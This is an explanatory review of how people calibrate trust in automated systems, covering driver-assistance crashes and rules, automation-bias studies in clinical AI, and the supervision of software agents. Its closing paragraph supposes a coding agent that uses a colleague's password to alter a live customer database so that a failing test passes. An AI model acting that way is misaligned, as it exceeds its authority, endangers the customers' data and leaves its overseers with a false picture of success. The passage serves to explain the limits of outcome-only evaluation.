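Making drivers watch the road doesn't teach them when the car will fail. In 2018, Trent Victor and colleagues reported a test-track experiment in which 76 people supervised a car that steered itself very reliably. Reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers also received explicit instructions about the system's limits. At the end of the drive, the car failed to avoid an obstacle, either a stationary car or a large bag. Twenty-one people (28%) crashed into the obstacle even though they were looking at it.

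Many of these drivers had apparently expected the car to act. Better monitoring would not have helped, because they were already looking. The experiment tested one failure in artificial conditions after a short drive, so the 28% figure does not estimate the rate on public roads. But it shows that attention and calibrated trust are separate problems. A driver may trust the car only as much as it deserves and still be reading a message when the car fails, or may watch closely but wait too long for the car to brake.

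An eyes-off-road alert addresses only the driver's attention, so it sounds the same whether or not the car can handle what is ahead. To calibrate trust, a car could tell the driver, ideally before she meets a stopped vehicle, that it will not slow for one at the current speed. She would also need to remember what the message meant.

Designers can also make the driver take part in the steering. The NTSB cites research on systems that let drivers adjust the steering easily but hold the centre of the lane less precisely. Drivers can feel these imperfections, which discourages them from relying too much on the system and keeps them more engaged. This benefit requires hands on the wheel, so hands-free systems don't provide it.

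The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* describes confidential Ford research from 2018–19 in which some drivers misunderstood features, stopped watching the road or didn't respond to warnings to take over. Ford says it improved the dashboard graphics and alerts before launch and has seen no sign of confusion since. NHTSA told the newspaper that it had received more than 2,000 reports of problems with Ford's BlueCruise, but that count doesn't show how many came from misunderstanding.

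### Names and marketing

A system's name can shape what drivers expect before they use it. Eric Teoh of the IIHS surveyed about 2,000 drivers on five partial-automation systems, telling them the systems' names but not the makes of car. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with about a third or fewer for each of the other names. Because respondents may never have used the systems, the survey doesn't show how owners behave once they are used to them.

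In 2020, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety ran an experiment in which people drove a partly automated car. Some were told the system was called "AutonoDrive" and got a briefing that stressed its convenience. Others were told the same system was called "DriveAssist" and got a briefing that stressed its limits. The "AutonoDrive" group more often overestimated what the car could do. Because the name and the briefing changed together, the experiment can't show how much of the difference was due to the name alone.

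Names don't explain all of the difference between systems. In an IIHS survey of owners, the share comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist to just over half for Super Cruise, with Autopilot in between. Super Cruise sounds less like self-driving than Autopilot, but it allows hands-free driving, which may suggest that the car needs little supervision. The owners also chose their cars, so the most trusting people may have bought particular brands.

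A California law in force since 2023 bans carmakers and dealers from naming or describing partial automation in a way that would make a reasonable person think the car drives itself. In December 2025, in a separate case under older rules, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" was misleading. By then Tesla had added "Supervised" to the name of its more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (FSD). A better name might keep new buyers from trusting the car too much at first, but they can't learn from it which hazards the car will miss.

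### The US investigations into Tesla

NHTSA closed a long investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024. Tesla had recalled about two million cars the previous December to add stronger checks that drivers were paying attention. The agency concluded that the original checks had been too weak for a system that drivers could use so freely, and that drivers had expected it to do more than it could. It then opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had solved the problem.

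In October 2025, NHTSA also began examining reports that cars using FSD had broken traffic laws, for example by running red lights. Emirates 24/7's *US opens probe of fatal Tesla Model 3 crash into Texas home* reports that in March 2026 the agency stepped up a separate investigation covering 3.2 million cars, because FSD might fail to detect poor visibility or warn drivers about it. Between 2016 and June 2026, NHTSA also opened nearly 50 special investigations into Tesla crashes in which it suspected that driver assistance was in use. About two dozen people died in those crashes. NHTSA opened these cases because it suspected the system was in use, so their number can't show how often the system caused a crash.

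### Waiting for the data in Katy

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. Three days later, the head of Tesla's AI work wrote that the driver had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator all the way down, and that the car had reached 73 mph (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

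The NTSB's preliminary findings of 15 July, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), supported the main points of both accounts. The driver had engaged FSD, but data recovered from the car indicated that he then overrode it by fully pressing the accelerator, and the car was going faster than 70 mph when it crashed. Fortune (2026) took this as a sign that the software was not to blame.

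Someone relying only on the driver's account could have counted the crash as a failure of FSD or a case of overtrust. Tesla's account was closer to the preliminary findings, but the company had an interest in how the crash was explained, and outsiders could not check its account until investigators had the data. The NTSB's findings, which it says may still change, show that the driver pressed the accelerator but not why. He may have mistaken it for the brake.

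A driver who overrides a system may still trust it too much. In August 2025, a Miami jury held Tesla partly responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. The driver had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, while he looked for a dropped phone. He said he had believed the car would brake for an obstacle.

An earlier crash near Spring, Texas, shows how wrong first reports can be. After a Tesla hit a tree there in April 2021, local officials said nobody had been in the driver's seat. The NTSB (2021) warned against drawing conclusions from its preliminary report. In its final report in 2023, the agency found that the driver had been at the wheel, drunk and speeding, and that Autopilot had not been in use.

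Cars don't always provide the data investigators need. In San Antonio, the module that should have recorded BlueCruise's sensor readings and camera images saved nothing about the crash. The NTSB says that without Ford's help, neither it nor the police could have determined whether BlueCruise was on in either crash. Drivers' accounts aren't a reliable substitute for this data. The Philadelphia driver estimated her speed at no more than 64 mph, at least 8 mph below her actual speed.

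### What the rules require

Requirements for driver monitoring differ greatly between Europe and the United States.

| Rules | Driver monitoring |
|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 171, in force since September 2024 in countries that apply it | Partial-automation systems approved under it must check that the driver is engaged, escalate their warnings if not, and bring the car to a stop if the driver doesn't respond. Carmakers must not mislead customers about what the system can do. |
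| European Union | New models since 2024, and all new cars since July 2026, must track the driver's gaze and warn of distraction, in manual driving as well as partial automation. |
| United States | No federal performance standard for driver monitoring. |

Euro NCAP's stricter tests are voluntary, but carmakers have to pass them to earn the top safety ratings. In the United States, the IIHS has rated driver monitoring and other safeguards since 2024, and its ratings are not legally binding either. In its first round, it gave 11 of 14 systems its lowest rating.

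In its BlueCruise report, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require driver monitors that add up short glances, recognise a phone held in the driver's line of sight and alert the driver sooner. It also asked for crash recorders that store data on partial automation. The NTSB can't compel NHTSA or carmakers to follow its recommendations. Since 2022, the EU has required recorders in new models to log the state of the car's safety systems, but NHTSA dropped a plan in 2025 to consider similar rules. Congress separately set a November 2024 deadline for a rule on technology to prevent drunk driving, but NHTSA has not issued one.

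A federal standard for emergency braking will apply to most new US cars from September 2029. Cars will have to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night, and start braking for one at speeds up to about 90 mph. The NTSB estimates that a car travelling at 74 mph, as in the San Antonio crash, would hit the stopped vehicle at about 39 mph if it began braking, without any action by the driver, at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. According to a study the NTSB cites, the lower impact speed would cut the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%.

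## Safety evidence from clinical AI

Clinicians who use AI usually have more time than a driver approaching a stopped car, and they have often examined the same scan or patient themselves. Researchers can also plant mistakes in the AI's advice and count how many clinicians catch them, but a similar test on a public road would be too dangerous. Much of this research concerns radiologists looking for breast cancer on mammograms (breast X-rays).

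### Before, beside or after the clinician's own reading

*The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* describes three ways of combining AI with a radiologist. As a "first reader", the AI analyses the images and the radiologist then reviews the areas it picked out. As a "concurrent reader", it shows its results while the radiologist is reading. As a "second reader", it shows them only after the radiologist has read the images alone.

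The order affects which mistakes someone can still catch. Suppose a radiologist alone finds 80% of cancers, the AI marks 90%, their misses are unrelated, and the radiologist accepts every correct mark:

- With the AI as first reader, she looks only at what it marked, so together they find 90%.
- With the AI as second reader, she has already found 80% of the cancers it misses, so together they find 98%.
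- With the AI as concurrent reader, the result depends on how carefully she searches the unmarked areas. If the marks distract her so much that she finds only 40% of the cancers there, together they find 94%.

Real differences are probably smaller, because people and software often miss the same difficult cases. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists' Assessment*, a review of research on lung scans, found two studies that compared the second and third arrangements. Radiologists' detection rate was about 2 percentage points higher with the AI as second reader, but they took longer.

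Having radiologists read a scan before they see the AI's advice helps only if they keep their correct answers. In an experiment reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan had six radiologists read 200 mammograms and secretly altered 30% of the AI's suggestions. The radiologists followed the wrong advice in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%) when they saw it first, and abandoned a correct answer for it in 61 of 180 (33.9%) when they saw it after their own reading.

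The first figure includes mistakes the radiologists would have made unaided, while the second includes only changes of mind, so advice given after they had read the scan may have been just as persuasive. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane still recommends reading the scan before seeing any advice, as "the cheapest available protection" against anchoring on someone else's answer. His own experiment gives little support for this recommendation, though six readers are too few to settle the matter.

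### Planted mistakes in mammography

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Each suggestion was a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

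| Radiologists | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI gave wrong advice, on 12 of the mammograms, inexperienced radiologists rated about two correctly on average, while very experienced radiologists rated five or six correctly. The inexperienced group was also the most likely to follow the AI when it rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was.

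These gaps overstate the harm done by wrong advice, because they compare it with correct advice instead of no advice. Radiologists would have misjudged some of the mammograms even without advice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, also points out that AI in clinical use is wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, and that no patient depended on the answers.

Later experiments have had conflicting results on how much experience protects people from being misled by AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries on brain scans, including some on which the AI had marked harmless features. Inexperienced readers called 63% of those scans unremarkable without AI, but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable both times. Each figure comes from only 30 readings.

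The AI may do more harm by failing to mark a cancer, because nothing then prompts the reader to look again. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had 10 readers from the UK's breast screening programme interpret 60 mammograms, first alone and then six weeks later with a commercial AI. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 of the mammograms. The median reader found 71% of these cancers (about 10) unaided but only 39% (five or six) with the AI.

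False marks on healthy breasts had the opposite effect, raising readers' specificity (the share of these breasts they correctly cleared) from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one such mammogram, which six of the 10 readers had wrongly flagged for further tests when reading alone. Only two flagged it after seeing the AI's marks, which had suspicion scores of just 10% and 35%. The low scores may have reassured readers.

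Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes. On the cancers the AI had missed, readers' eyes settled on slightly fewer points per second with the AI than without it (0.44 versus 0.47). This small change seems unlikely to explain the whole loss, so some readers may have looked at a cancer and dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked it.

People follow bad advice from other people as well as from machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Making clinicians more suspicious of AI would not fix a general tendency to defer to advice.

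### When clinicians ignore correct advice

Experiments that test only wrong advice can't measure how often clinicians reject good advice. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study from Singapore, counted both the disagreements in which the AI was right and those in which the radiologist was right.

| | Consultants | Senior residents | Junior residents |
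|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, reader missed a cancer | 157 | 215 | 502 |
| AI right, reader raised a false alarm | 17 | 23 | 58 |
| Reader right, AI missed a cancer | 66 | 60 | 97 |
| Reader right, AI raised a false alarm | 79 | 82 | 181 |
| Share of disagreements in which the AI was right | 55% | 63% | 67% |

If the consultants had accepted the AI's answer in every disagreement, they would have corrected 174 wrong readings and changed 145 correct ones to wrong. Junior residents would have corrected 560 and made 278 wrong, so they had more to gain from deferring to the AI. Readers could only reject advice they had already seen, so 174 and 560 are upper limits on how often each group rejected correct advice.

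In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues examined how radiologists combine an AI's prediction with their own judgement. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, even though both were based on the same X-ray, so they could become too confident when the two agreed. Because one person can make both mistakes, simply raising or lowering trust in the AI would correct one and worsen the other.

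The benefit of AI also varies between radiologists and is hard to predict. In a 2024 study of 140 radiologists and 15 chest X-ray tasks, Feiyang Yu and colleagues found that years of experience, specialty and familiarity with AI did not reliably predict who would benefit. Less accurate radiologists did not consistently gain more. The AI's errors strongly influenced the results.

This is compatible with Dratsch and colleagues' finding that experience partly protects against wrong advice. A confident expert may reject both wrong and right advice, and so could gain less from AI than a colleague who is easier to mislead.

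### The MASAI trial

Studies that plant errors in AI output show how people respond to those errors, but the effect on patients also depends on how often the AI is wrong and who else checks its work. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested AI in routine screening with nearly 106,000 women in Sweden. Half of the women, chosen at random, received standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram.

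For the other half, an AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. The table also includes two earlier results, on cancers found and workload, which Sánchez summarises.

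| | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Radiologists' reading workload | 44% lower | – |

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening. The trial met its goal of ruling out a rise of 20% or more in these cancers with AI. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Because that interval includes rises of up to 18%, the trial doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

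AI-supported screening found roughly 75 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 versus 93). Some of the additional cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm, but all of them raise the measured sensitivity. As Sánchez notes, the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many women received a diagnosis they did not need.

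### How a workflow can make up for misplaced trust

The MASAI results don't show that radiologists' trust was well calibrated. An accurate AI can improve screening even if radiologists trust it too much, because they gain more from its correct marks than they lose on its misses. In an invented example, 100 women have cancer and the AI marks 90 of the cancers:

| | Number of cancers | Found without AI | Found with AI by readers who overtrust it | Found with AI by well-calibrated readers |
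|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI marks the cancer | 90 | 72 | 81 | 81 |
| AI misses the cancer | 10 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 77 | 83 | 86 |

Overtrust makes readers miss three cancers they would otherwise have found, but they still find six more than readers without AI. At the same detection rates, they would lose that whole advantage if the AI missed more than a quarter of the cancers. In the test set used by Taib and colleagues, the AI missed 14 of 40 cancers (35%). Researchers choose such sets to study errors, so these results don't contradict MASAI.

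Radiologists in the Swedish workflow also did not have to decide whether to trust the AI enough to skip a second reading, because the risk score determined how many people read each mammogram. Researchers can test such a rule on past mammograms before anyone uses it.

Most of the risk comes from mammograms that the AI scores too low. These may be read by only one radiologist, with no AI mark to draw attention to a cancer. A screening programme can't detect these errors at the time of screening, so it has to keep counting interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, after the trial ends. In RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms*, Gommers says that radiologists need to feel accountable for their decisions and learn to question the AI's output.

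### Detection without AI after routine use

Doctors who use AI might become worse at the task without it, even if the AI helps while it is on. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) tested this at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, then used it on some days and not on others.

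The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%). The difference was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed, so the fall was mainly in less advanced growths. Doctors found six cancers before and eight afterwards, too few to compare.

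A before-and-after comparison can't show that AI caused the fall. The later patients included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, but were slightly younger, and younger people tend to have fewer. A clear difference remained after adjusting for age and sex, but the patients may have differed in other ways. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that it is unclear whether the later patients who had a colonoscopy without AI were chosen at random. The study also didn't report how long doctors spent examining the bowel. If they had less time after AI was introduced, they might have found fewer adenomas as a result.

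The doctors may also have kept their skill but searched less carefully on days when the AI was off. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers had removed it altogether. They counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

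| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, and neither group showed a significant change afterwards. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. But for the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from about 28% to 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The study was also a before-and-after comparison, and it excluded smaller polyps.

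Experienced doctors did not benefit from the AI even while using it. Pedersen and colleagues think some may have been averse to it, and report that its sound signal disturbed some doctors. Learning with AI might help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, linked it with better later performance, but they studied only six doctors.

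### Physicians using language models

A language model can offer a complete diagnosis with reasons, which takes a doctor more effort to check than a mark on a scan showing where to look. Sánchez describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. Their median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The physicians may have ignored good suggestions or asked poor questions, but the trial did not test either explanation.

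In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) built a version of GPT-4 to try to improve its collaboration with physicians. It compared its own assessment with the physician's and commented on the differences. In a trial with 70 physicians, one group saw the AI's opinion first and averaged 85%. The other group answered first, averaged 75%, and reached 82% after seeing the AI's opinion.

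When physicians answered first and then saw the AI's opinion, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored higher still on those decisions, by 8.9 percentage points. This is consistent with the AI usually outperforming unaided physicians, since it scored about as well alone as either group did with its help. The result might have been different if the AI's opinions had contained deliberate errors.

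The AI's second opinion also may not have been independent. The researchers told the model to analyse each case before considering the physician's answer, but the transcripts suggested that the answer influenced its analysis. The AI could then repeat a physician's wrong idea and seem to confirm it.

Another trial in Sánchez's review did include planted errors. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. For one group, the model's advice contained serious errors in three of the six cases, while the other group received unaltered advice. The physicians could choose whether to consult the model, but those with the faulty version still reasoned less accurately. Because all the physicians had been trained, the trial can't show whether the training reduced the harm, only that it didn't prevent it.

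### Did these studies measure trust?

Most of these studies measured decisions or outcomes rather than trust. MASAI counted cancers, the colonoscopy studies counted adenomas or polyps, and Taib and colleagues recorded accuracy and eye movements. Dratsch and colleagues also asked radiologists how accurate they thought the AI was, which is a belief about performance. Everett and colleagues asked physicians whether they were open to using AI for complex cases, and agreement rose from 91% to 99%, but this openness is an attitude to AI in general.

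A clinician's wrong answer after wrong AI advice is weak evidence of overtrust. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the AI had been right in all 10 cases before its first mistake, so an unsure radiologist had good reason to follow it.

Two studies came closer to measuring trust. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust* scored radiologists' trust at several points and separately checked whether they recommended the right follow-up for lung nodules. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked trainee radiologists why they had revised a reading. When they changed the category, they said about equally often that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked and that they trusted it more than their own judgement. When only their confidence changed, they mostly cited trust in the AI.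 In those cases, they may have become surer without looking at the image again.

### Patients deciding what to do

Patients who ask an AI whether they need a doctor are usually even less able to check the answer. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues asked 1,298 people in the UK to read medical scenarios and decide what might be wrong and where to seek care, using either a language model or whatever method they normally used.

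On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%, no better than people without them. The study measured decisions, not trust, and not all of the participants' mistakes came from rejecting good advice, since some people left out relevant symptoms when they described the case to the model.

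In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people imagined a consultation with a doctor who used AI, and the main outcome was trust. They reacted less favourably when the AI helped with diagnosis, but not if the doctor consulted it only after making an independent assessment. Their willingness to follow the doctor's advice changed less than their trust did, possibly because the imagined test results were worrying enough to act on anyway.

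*Trust Calibration and Patient Decision in AI-Supported Infectious Disease Triage* (Yang and Malliaris, 2026) sets out an experiment closer to the decision a patient faces. Participants accept or reject an AI's advice about a possible infection, while the researchers vary whether the advice is correct and how clear the feedback is. Feedback matters because a patient who stays home and recovers may never learn whether the advice was right.

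## Supervising software agents

Someone who supervises a software agent has to judge a whole job, rather than one piece of advice at a time as a clinician consulting an AI does. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool use that Anthropic, an AI company, sees from its business customers' agents.

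A software agent can take hundreds of actions on a single instruction. Suppose each action is right 99% of the time and any mistake spoils the job. A job of 10 actions then succeeds 90% of the time, but a job of 200 actions succeeds only 13% of the time. Real agents do better because they notice and fix some of their mistakes, but a user who has seen only short jobs may still expect too much of long ones. If an agent misreads the instruction early in a job, the user may not find out until the agent has based the rest of its work on the mistake. Each new model can also change what the agent does well, which makes the user's experience with it out of date.

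### Why one impressive success proves little

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, rates agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a human expert takes rather than how long the agent runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time, and the 80% horizon as the length at which it is expected to succeed four times in five. METR runs each agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks and fits a curve to the results.

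For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its results in May 2026, the 50% horizon was at least 16 hours. The 80% horizon was just over three hours, according to the news site Blockchain.News. So someone who has watched the model finish two days' work can still expect it to fail about one in five three-hour tasks.

A curve through those two points shows how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required reliability rises. If h is the 50% horizon and k sets how steep the curve is:

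chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / h)^k)

With h at 16 hours and an 80% chance at 3 hours, k is about 0.83.

| Required chance of success | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours |
| 90% | About 70 minutes |
| 99% | About 4 minutes |

The last two rows are extrapolations. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The 16-hour estimate for the 50% horizon is also uncertain, since METR calls measurements above that length unreliable with its current tasks. But if the true 50% horizon is longer and the 80% horizon stays the same, the curve would be flatter and the 99% horizon would be even shorter.

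Demonstrations can hide this, because a company that tries an agent on five unrelated 16-hour tasks has a 97% chance of having at least one success to show.

The 50% chance is also an average over tasks, and an agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. In METR's example, an agent using GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A success is therefore good evidence that the agent can do the same task again, but weaker evidence that it can do a different task of the same length. Users need to learn which kinds of task it can do, which is the problem of specificity again.

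METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Agents do worse when tasks are messier or when people judge the work as a whole. The human times come from experts who were new to the task, so an employee who knows the project might need much less than 16 hours for a "16-hour" task.

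### How supervision changes with experience

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval by default before it runs a command or changes a file. Users can turn off these requests and can interrupt the agent while it works. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working to when it stops. Anthropic interprets the increase as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder interprets the same figures less favourably, as showing that experienced users give the agent more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

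The rise in interruptions could have causes other than better monitoring. Someone who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, so switching to automatic approval may turn refusals into interruptions without improving control. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, and people who were disappointed with it early may have stopped using it before reaching 750 sessions. The figures are averages, so the people who approve everything may not be the people who interrupt. Not every interruption catches a mistake. In about a third, the user supplied missing context or corrections, but 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help.

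Users seem to gain experience quickly. Anthropic put average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week in a later study of about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026.

### Are fewer approvals a sign of overtrust?

Requiring users to approve every action may provide little protection. Users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that they eventually stop paying close attention to what they approve. This rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, since careful users would accept just as many requests if 93% of the actions were fine.

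Suppose an agent takes 200 actions to complete a job, and two of them are harmful. A developer who is asked to approve each action, but reads only one request in five properly, will catch 0.4 harmful actions on average. A colleague who lets the agent run and then tests the result might catch 70% of them, or 1.4 on average. The colleague supervises better as long as she can undo the damage, which she can't do if one of the actions was an email to every customer.

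Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of actions by its customers' agents are irreversible. If those actions were spread evenly, a 200-action job would include one or two. If agents asked for approval only before irreversible actions, users would get fewer requests and have more reason to read them.

Anthropic also found that people were involved in some way in 87% of tool uses on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Approving every step of a long job is impractical, and experienced users may take on more of the complex work, so the lower figure isn't necessarily a sign of overtrust. Claude Code also stops to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic says it may not be asking at the right moments.

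The move away from approvals looks sensible for code that developers test before release. It looks less sensible for actions that nobody can undo, and for law, medicine or finance, where checking the work may take as much expertise as doing it. Anthropic sells the product, and its figures don't include the share of harmful actions that users caught. Researchers could measure that share by planting harmful actions in an agent's work, as they planted wrong advice in the mammography experiments.

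### Developers who misjudged their own speed

People can learn from experience how far to trust an agent only if they can tell how well it performs, which is hard to do. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI tools. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

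One explanation is that developers don't do the same task both with and without AI. A developer who finishes in 119 minutes with AI never learns that the task would have taken 100 minutes without it. Developers notice crashes and failed tests more easily than lost time, so they could use a tool every day without correcting their belief about whether it makes them faster.

The slowdown is probably out of date. METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and newer tools. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new recruits took 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by then, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the speedup.

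Much of the problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI might have helped most. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to report how long each task took. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found speed-ups of 5% to 25% depending on the context.

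The developers' reluctance shows how much they had come to rely on AI, but they may have misjudged its benefits despite their confidence, as the developers in the first trial did.

### Code review when AI writes most of the code

Even if each developer supervises an agent well, the combined output may be more than colleagues can check. Developers usually submit changes as a "pull request", which someone else reviews before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

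The company roughly reached the goal after ten months, when AI wrote about 90% of pull requests. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The share that humans reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Reviews by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

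Because the total grew so much, these shares give an incomplete picture. The table converts them into rough numbers for every 100 pull requests the company originally handled:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With a written human comment | 39 | 65 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, yet the number that no human reviewed grew about ninefold.

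The reviewers seem to have been short of time, like the busy operators who missed failures in the control-room experiments. Overtrust is a less obvious explanation, because when He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as written by AI were just as likely as the others to get a human review. They also drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge once a human had started reviewing. However, nobody measured the reviewers' trust, and late in the study the company began approving some pull requests automatically, which took the decision away from individual reviewers.

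The study found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, and AI-written code didn't lead to an unusually high number of bug fixes within two weeks. These measures can miss security flaws, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. The company was also unusually keen on AI and put no limit on spending, so other firms may see smaller gains in output.

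Open-source projects show a similar trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter in projects related to AI research. Pull requests with signs of AI use were less likely to get a human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it.

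### Trusting an agent to stay within its authority

Reviewers mostly check whether code works. A supervisor also needs to know whether the agent did only what it had permission to do, and whether it reported its actions accurately. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test. The agent finds a colleague's password and uses it to change the live customer database, and the test then passes. The agent has shown skill but exceeded its authority, and an evaluation that scores only the final result would count this as a success.

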